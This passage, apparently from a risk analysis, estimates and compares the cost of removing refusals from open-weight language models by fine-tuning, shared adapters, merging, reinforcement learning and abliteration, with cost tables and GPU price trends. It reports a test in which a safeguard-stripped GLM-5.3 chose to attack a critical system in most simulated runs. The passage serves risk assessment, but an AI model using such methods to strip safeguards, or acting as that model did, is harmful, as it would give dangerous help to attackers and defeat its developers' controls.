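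Adapters cut the number of trained values by three to four orders of magnitude, but they cut the arithmetic by at most about a third. Volkov writes that "by extension, training cost" falls as much as the number of trained values, which greatly overstates the saving.

In at least one comparison, training with adapters removed more of a model's safety training than full fine-tuning did, even though adapters make a smaller change to the model. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) used identical data to train models that handle both images and text, some with adapters and some with full fine-tuning. The models trained with adapters were about as helpful as the others but complied with more harmful requests. The gap closed once the researchers removed the harmful examples from the data. They attribute the gap to adapters learning more readily from a small number of examples, which would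 also suit someone removing safeguards on a small budget.

### One person pays and the rest download

Adapters are also easy to share because they are small. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of a typical adapter for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 as about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model. Volkov's adapters for Llama 3 were under 100 megabytes, and anyone with a copy of the model could add one to remove its safeguards immediately.

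If F is the cost of removing the refusals, n the number of people who use the result and c the cost of downloading and installing it, then

cost per user = F/n + c

Suppose removing Kimi K2.5's safeguards cost $1,500 and the people who did it had published an adapter. The cost per user would be $1.50 with 1,000 users and 1.5 cents with 100,000. At that scale the fixed cost F hardly matters, and users are limited by the hardware they need to run the model. Doubling F would deter only the person who removes the safeguards.

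In practice, someone usually does the work and publishes the result. Volkov notes that a good modified version of Llama 3 70B was publicly available 20 days after Meta released the original. Gade and colleagues list similar releases for three families of open-weight models in 2023. In *Security Stress Test*, its evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FAR.AI found a single fixed text that bypassed the safeguards across many requests. Nobody can patch the released copies, so a shared bypass keeps working indefinitely, and a shared adapter works for as long as people keep copies of the model version it fits.

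A free uncensored model may be worse than a custom one. Gade and colleagues compared the $200 BadLlama with the highest-ranked public "uncensored" variant of Llama 2 13B. The public model refused 13% of the harmful requests, against BadLlama's 2%, though its refusal rate also fell to 2% with three tries per request. A patient user could therefore get nearly as few refusals from the free model, but a human rater found its answers less helpful in every category of misuse.

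People who download an adapter also have to trust whoever made it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that adapters circulate without any institutional review and that it is hard to tell from an adapter's weights whether it contains hidden behaviour. Liu and colleagues showed that the problem is practical by making a coding adapter that still improved the model's coding but also inserted a brand name into 85% of its answers about a certain company. Someone planning a crime has reason to worry, because a rival, a fraudster or the police could have published the adapter. Groups with money may prefer to spend the few hundred dollars and do the fine-tuning themselves.

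### Losing safeguards by accident

People also remove refusals by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on a popular collection of harmless instructions, the share of harmful requests whose answers got the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 32%. Deliberate removal has a much larger effect, but someone who later misuses an accidentally weakened model pays nothing for the fine-tuning.

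Such losses can spread through merging, which means combining the weights of several fine-tuned models, for example by averaging them, to get one model with all their skills. Merging is popular because it takes little compute and no further training. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several common methods in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* and found that they pass on misalignment along with expertise. A hobbyist who merges a good medical model with a good coding model could end up with one that no longer refuses harmful requests, if earlier fine-tuning had damaged the refusals of either model.

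Merging does no such damage when all the original models are safe. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports results for all ten possible pairs of five fine-tuned models that still refused. The merged models complied with almost no harmful requests. For *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model with 1 billion weights to refuse harmful requests and another to recognise them, then merged the two in four different ways. Refusal survived every time, but the ability to recognise harmful requests was largely lost. They attribute this to the size of the changes, since refusal training had altered each layer four to five times as much as the other training had. The outcome of merging a safe model with an unsafe one may therefore depend on which training changed the weights more, though one very small model is weak evidence for a general rule.

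A person can also merge a finished model with its base model, the version from before the later training stages. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B for an unrelated purpose, to make the models' confidence match their accuracy. As the share of the base model grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The researchers argue that this adds no new risk, since the base model is already public and the merged model is at least as safe.

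That argument holds only where the developer has published the base model, and it leaves out usability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that post-training makes a model's abilities much easier to reach. A mixture that keeps most of that benefit but loses some of the safety training could be more useful to a criminal than the base model, even if both have the same knowledge.

Merging can also restore safety lost in fine-tuning, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews methods for doing this. They may help a company that has weakened its model's safeguards by accident, but people who removed the refusals on purpose have no reason to use them.

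### Moving an adapter to another model

An adapter depends on the model it was trained on. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) describes this dependence as a key limitation, because users normally have to retrain or discard their adapters when a developer replaces the model. Sometimes the old adapter can't be attached to the new model at all. *Heirloom* gives the example of a successor with fewer layers, a different internal design in three-quarters of them, and a larger vocabulary.

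An adapter trained on one version of a model often works to some extent on another version with the same design. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, then updated the model with further training on scientific papers, product reviews and news. The old adapter did worse on every updated version than on the original, but always better than no adapter. Liu and colleagues moved adapters from the base version of Llama 2 to the chat version, with mixed results. The score rose from 28% to 31% with a maths adapter but fell from 14% to 12% with a coding adapter. The hidden behaviour also carried over unevenly. The brand name appeared in 60% of answers with the maths adapter, down from 92.5% on the original model, and in 15% with the coding adapter, down from 85%.

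Researchers are also working on ways to convert an adapter made for one model so that it works on another. *GRAFT* (2026) reviews several, including one that uses the old model to generate training data for the new one. *Cross-LoRA* converts adapters between the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families without data or further training. These projects all transferred ordinary skills, and an adapter that removes refusals might transfer better or worse.

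Retraining an adapter for a new model probably adds little to the cost of removing safeguards. Xu and colleagues assume that retraining an ordinary adapter takes about four GPU-hours, or $8 at $2 an hour. The training data took more effort to make, but it isn't tied to any model, so a group can reuse it on each new release. Volkov's data came from projects on Llama 2 and also worked on Llama 3.

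## What grader-driven reinforcement learning and abliteration have cost

Grader-driven reinforcement learning and abliteration both remove refusals without the example answers that supervised fine-tuning requires. Reinforcement learning uses extra compute instead, because the model has to write its own answers for the grader to score. Abliteration requires access to the model's internals, so that someone can find what produces the refusals and suppress it with little or no training.

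### Reinforcement learning from a single request

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed the refusals of 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion weights. In one version of the experiment, they trained each model on just one harmful request, with no example answer. The request was fairly mild and didn't mention violence or crime, but the models became more willing to help with many unrelated kinds of harm. The researchers suggest that the training suppresses a safety behaviour that applies to all these kinds of harm, which would fit the thin-layer account.

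They rated each method by multiplying compliance by the share of the model's original ability that survived:

overall score = compliance × (ability after removal / ability before removal)

This score resembles Dombrowski and colleagues' effective dangerous capability, except that a weak model can score 100% if it complies with everything and is undamaged. On average, models trained on a single request scored 79%, and those trained on a larger set scored 81%. Abliterated versions of the same models scored 69%.

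The results for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, show what the averages conceal.

| Test | As released | Trained on one request | Trained on many requests | Abliterated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance across 44 kinds of harmful request | 13% | 93% | 91% | 70% |
| Compliance on a test that also scores the quality of the answer | 0% | 46% | 61% | 18% |
| Grade-school maths | 79% | 82% | 83% | 78% |
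| Following instructions | 69% | 59% | 67% | 66% |

*Selected results for gpt-oss-20b from Russinovich and colleagues.*

The model trained on one request lost about a seventh of its score for following instructions, but its scores rose on four of the other five ability tests, so its average did not fall. Its compliance was also half as high on the test that takes quality into account, which suggests that many of its answers were too vague or unconvincing to be much use. Training on many requests gave better results on both measures. Cutting the data to a single request may therefore not be worthwhile, especially since requests without answers cost almost nothing to collect.

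The comparison with abliteration is somewhat unfair because Russinovich and colleagues adjusted their own method for each model family, while the abliterated models were versions that other people had already published. Some of the 10- to 12-point lead may come from that adjustment. The 69% is still useful to an analyst as an estimate of what someone gets from a free download without doing any work.

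In a summary of the research for a wider audience, Microsoft (2026) adds that refusal training still reduces harmful output in many real deployments. This is true only when people use the model as released.

### What it would cost on a larger model

Training on one request doesn't mean doing very little computing. The model has to keep writing answers to that request, and the grader has to read them. In the rule of thumb for compute, writing a token takes about two operations per active weight and training on it takes about six:

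supervised fine-tuning: 6 × N × D

reinforcement learning: (2 + 6) × N × D + the grader's work

In theory that is only a third more per token, before counting the grader. The difference is larger in practice because the processors are idle much of the time while the model writes answers. The grader in the Microsoft study was a commercial model, so its fees would add to the cost.

Memory matters more as models grow. Compare one of the 14-billion-weight models in the study with GLM-5, which has 744 billion weights but uses only 40 billion of them per token. GLM-5 needs about three times as much arithmetic for each token, but it has 53 times as many weights to store. At the 12 bytes per weight that Volkov cites for full fine-tuning, it would need

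744 billion × 12 bytes ≈ 8,900 gigabytes

or 112 processors with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per processor, they would cost about $5,400 a day. If someone trained only an adapter and compressed the frozen weights to half a byte each, the weights would take up 372 gigabytes. They would then fit on one eight-processor server, which costs $384 a day.

The cost of reinforcement learning on a near-frontier model therefore depends largely on whether an adapter is enough, and there is some evidence that it is. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of a defence against removal, used this kind of training on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, once with an adapter and once by changing all the weights. Both runs removed the refusals. A result from one model is weak evidence about a model 50 times its size, but a group with a small budget would have good reason to try the adapter first.

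In the same study, the researchers had trained the model to give plausible but wrong answers if anyone removed its refusals. After removal, it complied in detail and the grader scored it highly, but between 53% and 65% of its answers contained a fatal flaw, compared with 7% to 8% for ordinary models without the defence. (In a second evaluation, with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, the figures were 36% to 38% and 9% to 16% respectively.) The grader rewarded answers for being direct and detailed but could not check whether they would work, so someone who relied on the training score would think the removal had succeeded.

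The figure for the ordinary models was low, so reinforcement learning did not itself add many errors to their answers. For a model without such a defence, high compliance therefore probably means mostly usable answers, within the limits of what the model knows.

### Trying to add dangerous ability

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether further training could extend those limits. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. It used the same reinforcement learning system that it uses for its reasoning models.

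Removing the refusals was the easy part. A training stage that rewarded compliance brought refusals of harmful requests close to 0% without lowering the model's score on a test of difficult science questions, and this needed only mild adjustment of the training settings.

To improve the model's ability in biology, Wallace and colleagues trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, some of which they built for the purpose. Its scores rose substantially on many of the tests. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it always refused, while the modified model beat the estimated expert score of 20%. The modified model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the browser and the loss of refusals.

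The extra training achieved very little in cybersecurity. Training on 264 challenges from hacking competitions raised the model's score on the hardest challenges by less than the margin of error. The model solved none of the exercises in simulated computer networks unless it had hints. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not unlock any hidden ability. Most of the failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

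OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with its closed model o3. The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the in-house biology tests and lower on the others, though the two were about level on a set of outside tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" threshold in either field. In biology, that threshold means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

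Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. This budget is an assumption, not a reported cost, and it covers the whole attempt to add dangerous ability. Nothing in the study suggests that someone who only wants compliance would need a million dollars, and the Kimi K2.5 result shows that a much larger model can be made compliant for under $500 in compute.

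An analyst should therefore estimate the costs of compliance and added ability separately. Making a model comply is cheap and requires no knowledge of biology or hacking. Adding ability requires experts to build the training data, and their pay doesn't fall when compute gets cheaper. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

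Their results may still understate what a determined attacker could do. They used fairly simple tools and little data, and they didn't put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI was also deciding whether to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. The cybersecurity result is now a poor guide to risk because it depended on the general weaknesses of a 2025 model. GLM-5.3, released a year later, can build complete cyberattacks without further training by the attacker.

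Neither the Microsoft nor the OpenAI team worked on a model close to a trillion weights. They judged the modified models with benchmarks and automatic graders, and did not test how much the models would help a person in a real attempt.

### Abliteration and the GLM-5.3 test

At each step, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in this space largely controls refusal, and that suppressing it makes a model stop refusing. Finding the direction requires requests labelled as harmful or harmless, but no answers to them. It also requires access to the model's weights, which ordinary websites and programming interfaces don't provide.

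In Anthropic's September 2026 test, removing safeguards from GLM-5.3, a near-frontier model, took about 2,200 GPU-hours ($4,400), and an experienced team would need an estimated 600 ($1,200). Refusals fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%. These figures come second-hand from Vonk, whose account does agree with Anthropic's own report, by Fasano and colleagues, that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of attempts.

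On eight GPUs, 2,200 GPU-hours would take eleven and a half days and 600 would take about three. Vonk reports that other people had put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release, which roughly fits the lower estimate. This is only weak evidence for that estimate, because those people may have used more GPUs or accepted a cruder result.

The two estimates probably differ because abliteration needs so much adapting to each model. It failed on the largest model that Dombrowski and colleagues tried. Russinovich and colleagues left several model families out of their comparison with a related way of editing weights because the published code would have needed substantial re-engineering. A group that has solved these problems for one model can reuse much of the work on that model's successor, provided the design hasn't changed much.

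Anthropic also compared abliteration with two simpler techniques that don't change the weights. It ran each of the three 50 times in a simulation where GLM-5.3 had to choose whether to attack a critical system. The model attacked in 64% of runs with one of the simpler techniques, 92% with the other and 100% after abliteration. The difference between 92% and 100% is four runs out of 50, which could be chance. So for this model, the $4,400 bought little that wasn't available almost free, apart from the convenience of not having to use a trick each time.

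Fasano and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's own Claude models, on which the techniques did not succeed. But Vonk points out that only one of the three techniques could be tried on Claude. Anthropic's interface doesn't allow the second, and abliteration requires weights that outsiders don't have. The contrast mainly reflects the difference between open and closed weights, and it is much weaker evidence about whether Claude's refusal training would be harder to remove.

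Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 competes with them at a low price. Anthropic also ends its report by calling for government testing of later GLM models. The chipmaker Nvidia has a commercial interest on the other side. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with those of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models.

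The measured 2,200 GPU-hours doesn't look like an attempt to exaggerate the danger of open models. A company trying to do that would want removal to look cheap, and 2,200 GPU-hours is far more than the Kimi K2.5 budget would have bought. The 600-hour figure deserves more caution because it rests on Anthropic's judgement of how much work a practised team could skip, and it comes from a footnote.

Vonk notes that Z.ai says it held back the weights for two weeks after launching GLM-5.3 to finish safety testing and strengthen the model. This did not prevent the model's refusals from being removed.

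### What each route requires

Merging a published adapter into the weights is by far the cheapest route when one exists, as it usually does for popular open-weight models. A thief with a copy of a closed model would have to use one of the other three routes, because nobody outside the developer could have made an adapter for it.

Of those methods, supervised fine-tuning has the lowest published cost for a near-frontier model, but the others need less data. Reinforcement learning makes most sense for a group that already has the equipment and wants to add capabilities as well as remove refusals. Abliteration suits people who understand how models work internally and expect to repeat the job.

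| Route | Data | Compute | Skill | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Harmful requests with compliant answers, from 10 to about 18,000 in published cases | Under $3 for a repeat run on a 70-billion-weight model; under $500 for Kimi K2.5 | Ordinary fine-tuning experience; about ten expert hours for Kimi K2.5 | The weights, or in some cases a developer's fine-tuning service |
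| Merging a ready-made adapter | None | Almost none beyond what it takes to run the model | Enough to install and run a model | The weights, and an adapter made for that model or a close relative |
| Grader-driven reinforcement learning | Harmful requests without answers; one can be enough | Roughly $400 a day with an adapter or $5,400 a day without, estimated for a model the size of GLM-5, plus the grader | Experience with reinforcement learning; subject experts as well if the aim is to add ability | The weights, and a grader willing to score harmful answers |
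| Abliteration | Harmful and harmless requests without answers | About 2,200 GPU-hours ($4,400) for GLM-5.3; an estimated 600 ($1,200) for an experienced team | Knowledge of model internals, and time to adapt the method to each design | The weights, and the ability to observe the model's internal activity |

*Dollar figures leave out wages. The daily costs for reinforcement learning assume $2 per GPU-hour and cover only the processors needed to hold the model.*

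## Whether removal has become cheaper since 2022

Removing refusals from a model of a given ability has become much cheaper since 2022. Published figures show no similar fall in the cost of removing them from the best open model available at the time, and the highest compute cost is also the most recent.

The clearest claim of a falling trend comes from Volkov, who wrote in 2024 that algorithmic improvements had cut safeguard removal from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. That is true of the models Volkov compared, but those models also got smaller over the same period.

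### The published bills

| Year | Model | Data | Bill | Weights in billions (active) | Per billion weights | Per billion active weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, through a fine-tuning service | 10 examples | under $0.20 | undisclosed | unknown | unknown |
| 2023 | Llama 2 13B | about 18,000 pairs | under $200 | 13 (13) | $15 | $15 |
| 2023 | Llama 2 70B | about 5,000 pairs | under $200, including the data | 70 (70) | $2.90 | $2.90 |
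| 2024 | Llama 3 8B | reused from earlier projects | under $0.50 | 8 (8) | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | reused from earlier projects | under $2.50 | 70 (70) | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | new examples, $16 of the bill | $25 | 31 (31) | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | new examples, $5 of the bill | $9 | 120 (5) | $0.08 | $1.80 |
| 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | example answers | under $500 | 1,000 (32) | $0.50 | $16 |
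| 2026 | GLM-5.3 | requests without answers | $4,400, or an estimated $1,200 for a practised team | 744 (40) | $5.90, or $1.60 | $110, or $30 |

*Wages are left out. Where the bill is an upper limit, so are the figures per billion. The last row assumes that GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.*

These rows can show almost any trend, depending on the starting point. The cost of removing safeguards from a leading open model rose at least sixfold, from under $200 for Llama 2 70B in 2023 to under $500 for Kimi K2.5 and then to between $1,200 and $4,400 for GLM-5.3. But Llama 3 70B was also a leading open model, and removing its safeguards cost under $2.50. With that row included, the cost falls about 80-fold in nine months and then rises about 200-fold in under two years. The real cost can't have changed like that, so most of the variation must come from differences in what the researchers did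 and counted.

Adjusting for model size doesn't settle whether removal has become cheaper, because the answer depends on which models are compared. In 2023, removal cost at most $15 per billion weights for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 and at most $2.90 for the 70-billion-weight version, since both had the same upper limit on total cost. For the 2026 models, the figure is $0.50 for Kimi K2.5 and between $1.60 and $5.90 for GLM-5.3. Compared with Llama 2 70B, the drop to Kimi K2.5 is less than sixfold, and the GLM-5.3 range includes the 2023 figure. Per billion active weights, both 2026 models cost more than Llama 2 70B did.

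The Gemma and gpt-oss rows are a useful check because the same team modified both models in the same project. Their costs differ by a factor of about ten per billion weights, but only by a factor of about two per billion active weights, so active weights are the better divisor for a short fine-tuning run. Neither divisor suits a bill like the one for GLM-5.3, which probably went mostly on trial and checking, because the number of failed attempts has no fixed relation to the size of the model.

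The comparison is also loose for other reasons. Several of the bills are upper limits, the $4,400 is a measured number of hours multiplied by an assumed price, and the $1,200 is a guess about a team that didn't do the work. Llama 2 70B's bill covers making the training data, while the bills for Llama 3 cover only a repeat run. The hourly rates ranged from $1.50 to $6.25. GLM-5.3 is the only model in the table whose refusals were reduced by abliteration, and it still refused up to 12% of harmful requests. The Gemma and gpt-oss copies only had to have weakened refusals.

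### A model of fixed ability

Volkov's appendix explains where the three figures came from. The comparison covers models that score about as well as Llama 3 8B on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam. For 2022, Volkov started from a project that had fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama in 24 GPU-hours and scaled the time up to the 65-billion version:

24 × 65/7 ≈ 223 GPU-hours

That project was meant to teach a raw model to follow instructions, and it removed no refusals. Both the project and the model date from 2023. The middle figure comes from BadLlama's work on Llama 2 13B, by private communication, and that model was probably weaker than the other two. The last figure, five minutes, is the time Llama 3 8B took.

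From 223 hours to five minutes is a fall of about 2,700 times. Volkov also modified a 70-billion-weight model, which took 45 minutes, and this allows a rough division of the credit:

223 hours → 45 minutes, at about the same size: 300 times less

45 minutes → 5 minutes, from 70 billion weights to 8 billion: 9 times less

Smaller models therefore account for a factor of nine, and everything else for a factor of 300. The factor of 300 overstates the reduction, because it compares an extrapolation from another group's project, which wasn't trying to be fast, with a run that Volkov had optimised for speed.

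The factor of nine matters more for the future because it can recur without any work on safeguard removal. Volkov notes that models with 65 billion, 8 billion and 3.8 billion weights all scored about 68% on the exam, so the model size needed for that score fell 17-fold. Llama 3 8B could be modified in half an hour on a free cloud service.

This fixed-ability comparison suits an analyst worried about a particular ability, such as writing working attacks on software. Once a large open model has the ability, smaller ones are likely to follow, and an unaligned copy gets cheaper each time. For an analyst worried about attackers keeping pace with the best defences, the cost of removing safeguards from the newest open model is more relevant. The fixed-ability comparison can mislead because a small model can match a large one on an exam and still be worse at long, practical work.

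Volkov expected costs to fall by a further two to ten times in 2025, but the published bills don't show such a fall. At the $6.25 an hour the team paid, its bills work out to about 1.4 GPU-hours of training for Gemma 4 31B and 0.6 for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 0.75 for Llama 3 70B two years earlier. The team wasn't trying to reach the lowest possible cost, so this is weak evidence that such a fall was impossible. Perhaps hardly anyone still cares about cutting the cost, since the saving would be only a dollar or two.

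### Better methods and less data

Volkov attributes the speed to compressing the frozen weights, which cut the model's memory use to a quarter, and to better scheduling of work on the processor, which made training eight times faster. Like adapters, both techniques were ordinary practice by 2024, and a group starting today gets them free with standard software.

Newer methods in the same study cut training time for the 8-billion-weight model from five minutes to one, and for the 70-billion one from 45 minutes to 30. At the highest price consistent with Volkov's figures, the 15 minutes saved on the larger model are worth about 83 cents. The training run is now so cheap that making it faster hardly changes the cost of removal. Data, failed attempts and testing account for the rest of the cost, and faster training reduces only part of that.

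The amount of data needed has fallen less than a comparison of BadLlama's 18,000 pairs with the single request in Microsoft's 2026 work suggests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites another early project, known as "shadow alignment", that needed only about a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues needed ten in 2023. Researchers learned very early that a handful of examples was enough, and they used larger datasets mostly to get more thorough results.

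The cheapest removal in the table, the 20-cent result on GPT-3.5 Turbo, is also one of the oldest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still uses it as its main example, arguing that limits on open weights would not fix this weakness because it affects any model whose developer sells fine-tuning. That point is fair, but the result has remained the cheapest for three years, which suggests that the minimum cost stopped falling almost immediately.

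### GPU rental prices

Rental prices fell in 2025 and rose in 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* reports that Amazon's cloud service cut its rate for the H100, the Nvidia processor that most price indexes follow, by about 44% in June 2025. By the end of the year, some smaller firms were charging as little as $1.49 an hour.

Prices rose again as demand caught up. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), an H100 on a one-year contract went from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Short-term rentals were harder to get, because providers tend to keep the posted price steady and run out. Someone removing safeguards from a large model needs a single server for a day or two, but SemiAnalysis found that on-demand rentals of every type of GPU were sold out and that some large providers had stopped renting out single servers.

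The hourly rate for renting an H100 reached $3.28 on 7 September, up 22% in a month, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). By mid-October it was $2.74 in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late November, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the H100's rental price rose in the week to 28 November.

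Applied to the 2,200 GPU-hours for GLM-5.3, these prices give

October 2025: 2,200 × $1.70 = $3,740

March 2026: 2,200 × $2.35 = $5,170

September 2026: 2,200 × $3.28 = $7,216

The same work would have cost nearly twice as much in September 2026 as eleven months earlier. This comparison exaggerates the rise somewhat, because the first two prices are for year-long contracts and the third is an hourly rate. The usual $4,400 figure is based on $2 an hour, which was therefore low for the month Anthropic reported its test.

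Cheaper rental can't explain a fall in removal costs after 2025, because the H100's rental price did not fall lastingly. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest processors and from $1.35 to $1.60 for the H100's generation, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group. Small movements mean little because the mix of listings changes from month to month. A hobbyist modifying a small model can use an old processor, so the shortage would hardly have affected them.

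### Ready-made tools and AI agents

Abliteration once required someone to choose by hand which layer of the network to edit and how strongly. Public tools now set both by automated search. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, says the process needs a few hundred prompts and a single GPU, and ran the whole process that way on models of up to 32 billion weights.

The tools replace labour with compute. They may raise the compute bill, since an automated search tries many edits that a specialist would skip. They also lag behind new model designs. One public toolkit that worked on a small Qwen model from 2024 did not support its 2026 counterpart when Young tried it. A group working on the newest large model often has to adapt the software, and Anthropic's 2,200 hours probably include some of that work.

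AI agents could close this gap, because they are good at adapting software. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* treats the removal of safeguards from open-weight biological models, which work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text, as one way language-model agents add to biological risk. The same reasoning applies to language models. Many companies ask agents to help with fine-tuning, so the developer of a closed agent would have trouble telling when someone is using it to remove safeguards. An agent running on an open model whose safeguards have already been removed would not refuse.

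The table doesn't show how much labour an agent saves, but the figures for Kimi K2.5 allow a rough estimate. Its ten hours of expert labour would cost $1,000 at $100 an hour, twice the $500 limit on compute. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis was paying about $5 per million tokens for its own use of agents. At that price, if an agent could do the whole job in 20 million tokens, which is a guess, the labour would cost $100 and the total would fall from $1,500 to $600. No plausible improvement in training methods would save as much as $900.

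Agents make a larger difference to people who have no expert to hire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack either the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. An agent supplies skill but not incentive, so it would help those among them who lack the skill. A table of costs wouldn't show this difference, because their earlier obstacle was finding a willing specialist.

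Agents also offset a small part of the savings they bring, because running them adds to the demand that pushed up compute rental prices. SemiAnalysis names teams of agents running continuously as the most visible cause of that demand.

### Larger models

The models have grown quickly. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion weights in 2023. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives 671 billion for DeepSeek R1, which uses only 37 billion of them at a time, and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI presented as an open model with its weights to follow.

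Costs haven't grown in step with model size because each token uses only a model's active weights. *GLM-5* has about twice as many weights as GLM-4.5, an earlier model in the series (744 billion against 355 billion), but only a quarter more active ones (40 billion against 32 billion). Each token therefore takes little more arithmetic to process, though holding the model takes about twice as much memory.

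Kimi K3 would need still more processors. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 1,400 gigabytes, enough to fill 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each. That means renting three eight-processor servers, which would cost $48 an hour at $2 per processor per hour. Kimi K2.5 fitted on one server, at $16 an hour. If the cost per billion weights were the same as for Kimi K2.5, removing K3's refusals would cost about $1,400 in compute. At the GLM-5.3 rates, it would cost between $4,500 and $16,500. These projections rest on two imperfect data points and could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but they suggest that growth in model size can cancel much of the progress made elsewhere in lowering the cost.

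It is less clear whether large models are also harder to modify successfully. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes abliteration as uncertain at frontier scale and often damaging to the model. Dombrowski and colleagues failed with the largest Llama, which fits that view, but Anthropic's success with GLM-5.3 shows that persistence can overcome the problem. Young, however, cites a comparison of 24 open models in which the developer's approach to safety training and the model's design predicted how easily refusals could be removed, but size did not.

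### Whether newer models resist removal better

If developers were getting better at safety training, a newer model might keep more of its refusals after the same removal procedure. Resistance to jailbreak prompts is weak evidence that it would. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found that GLM-5.2 may resist these prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that anyone running such a model on their own machines can still get around its safeguards.

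Young's study is the most direct test because it fixed the amount of effort and measured how much refusal was left. The costs in the table come from teams that mostly kept working until the refusals were nearly gone. The developer of a newer form of abliteration had reported that the standard technique worked easily on older models but that the latest ones resisted it, and nobody had checked this independently.

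The study compared five pairs of older and newer models. The four main pairs came from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Their models had 22 billion to 32 billion weights, and the newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one. The fifth pair matched a small 2024 Qwen model with a smaller one from 2026. Young edited each model with three or four direction-based methods, which suppress one or a few directions linked to refusal. In a separate edit, Young used the newer method, which adjusts the weights until harmful requests produce much the same internal activity as harmless ones, without looking for a direction.

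Each search had 100 attempts. Young considered only the attempts that barely changed the model's responses to harmless prompts, and kept the one with the fewest refusals. Young then gave the resulting model 972 new harmful requests and used an automatic judge to count the refusals.

Young predicted that the newer model in every pair would keep more refusal with every method, but that was not always the case. After direction-based removal, the newer release kept between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the older one. With the newer method, the range was 26 points less to 34 points more. The newer method held up better than the direction-based ones on the latest Gemma and OLMo models, as its developer would have expected, but apparently worse on the latest Qwen.

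Most of these differences are unreliable. Repeating a search with a different random starting point changes the result, and only the increase for OLMo after direction-based removal was clearly larger than that variation. For Gemma, the increase came entirely from a set of requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma kept less refusal than the older one. An auditor who tested only one model family, or used only one set of questions, could have confidently reported either trend.

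A newer model can also refuse more after an edit for reasons unrelated to better safety training. It may have refused more to begin with. Four of the eight larger models, both Gemma and both OLMo, have a design that prevents part of a direction-based edit from taking effect. In the small pair, the newer model is also the smaller one, so we can't separate the effects of age and size.

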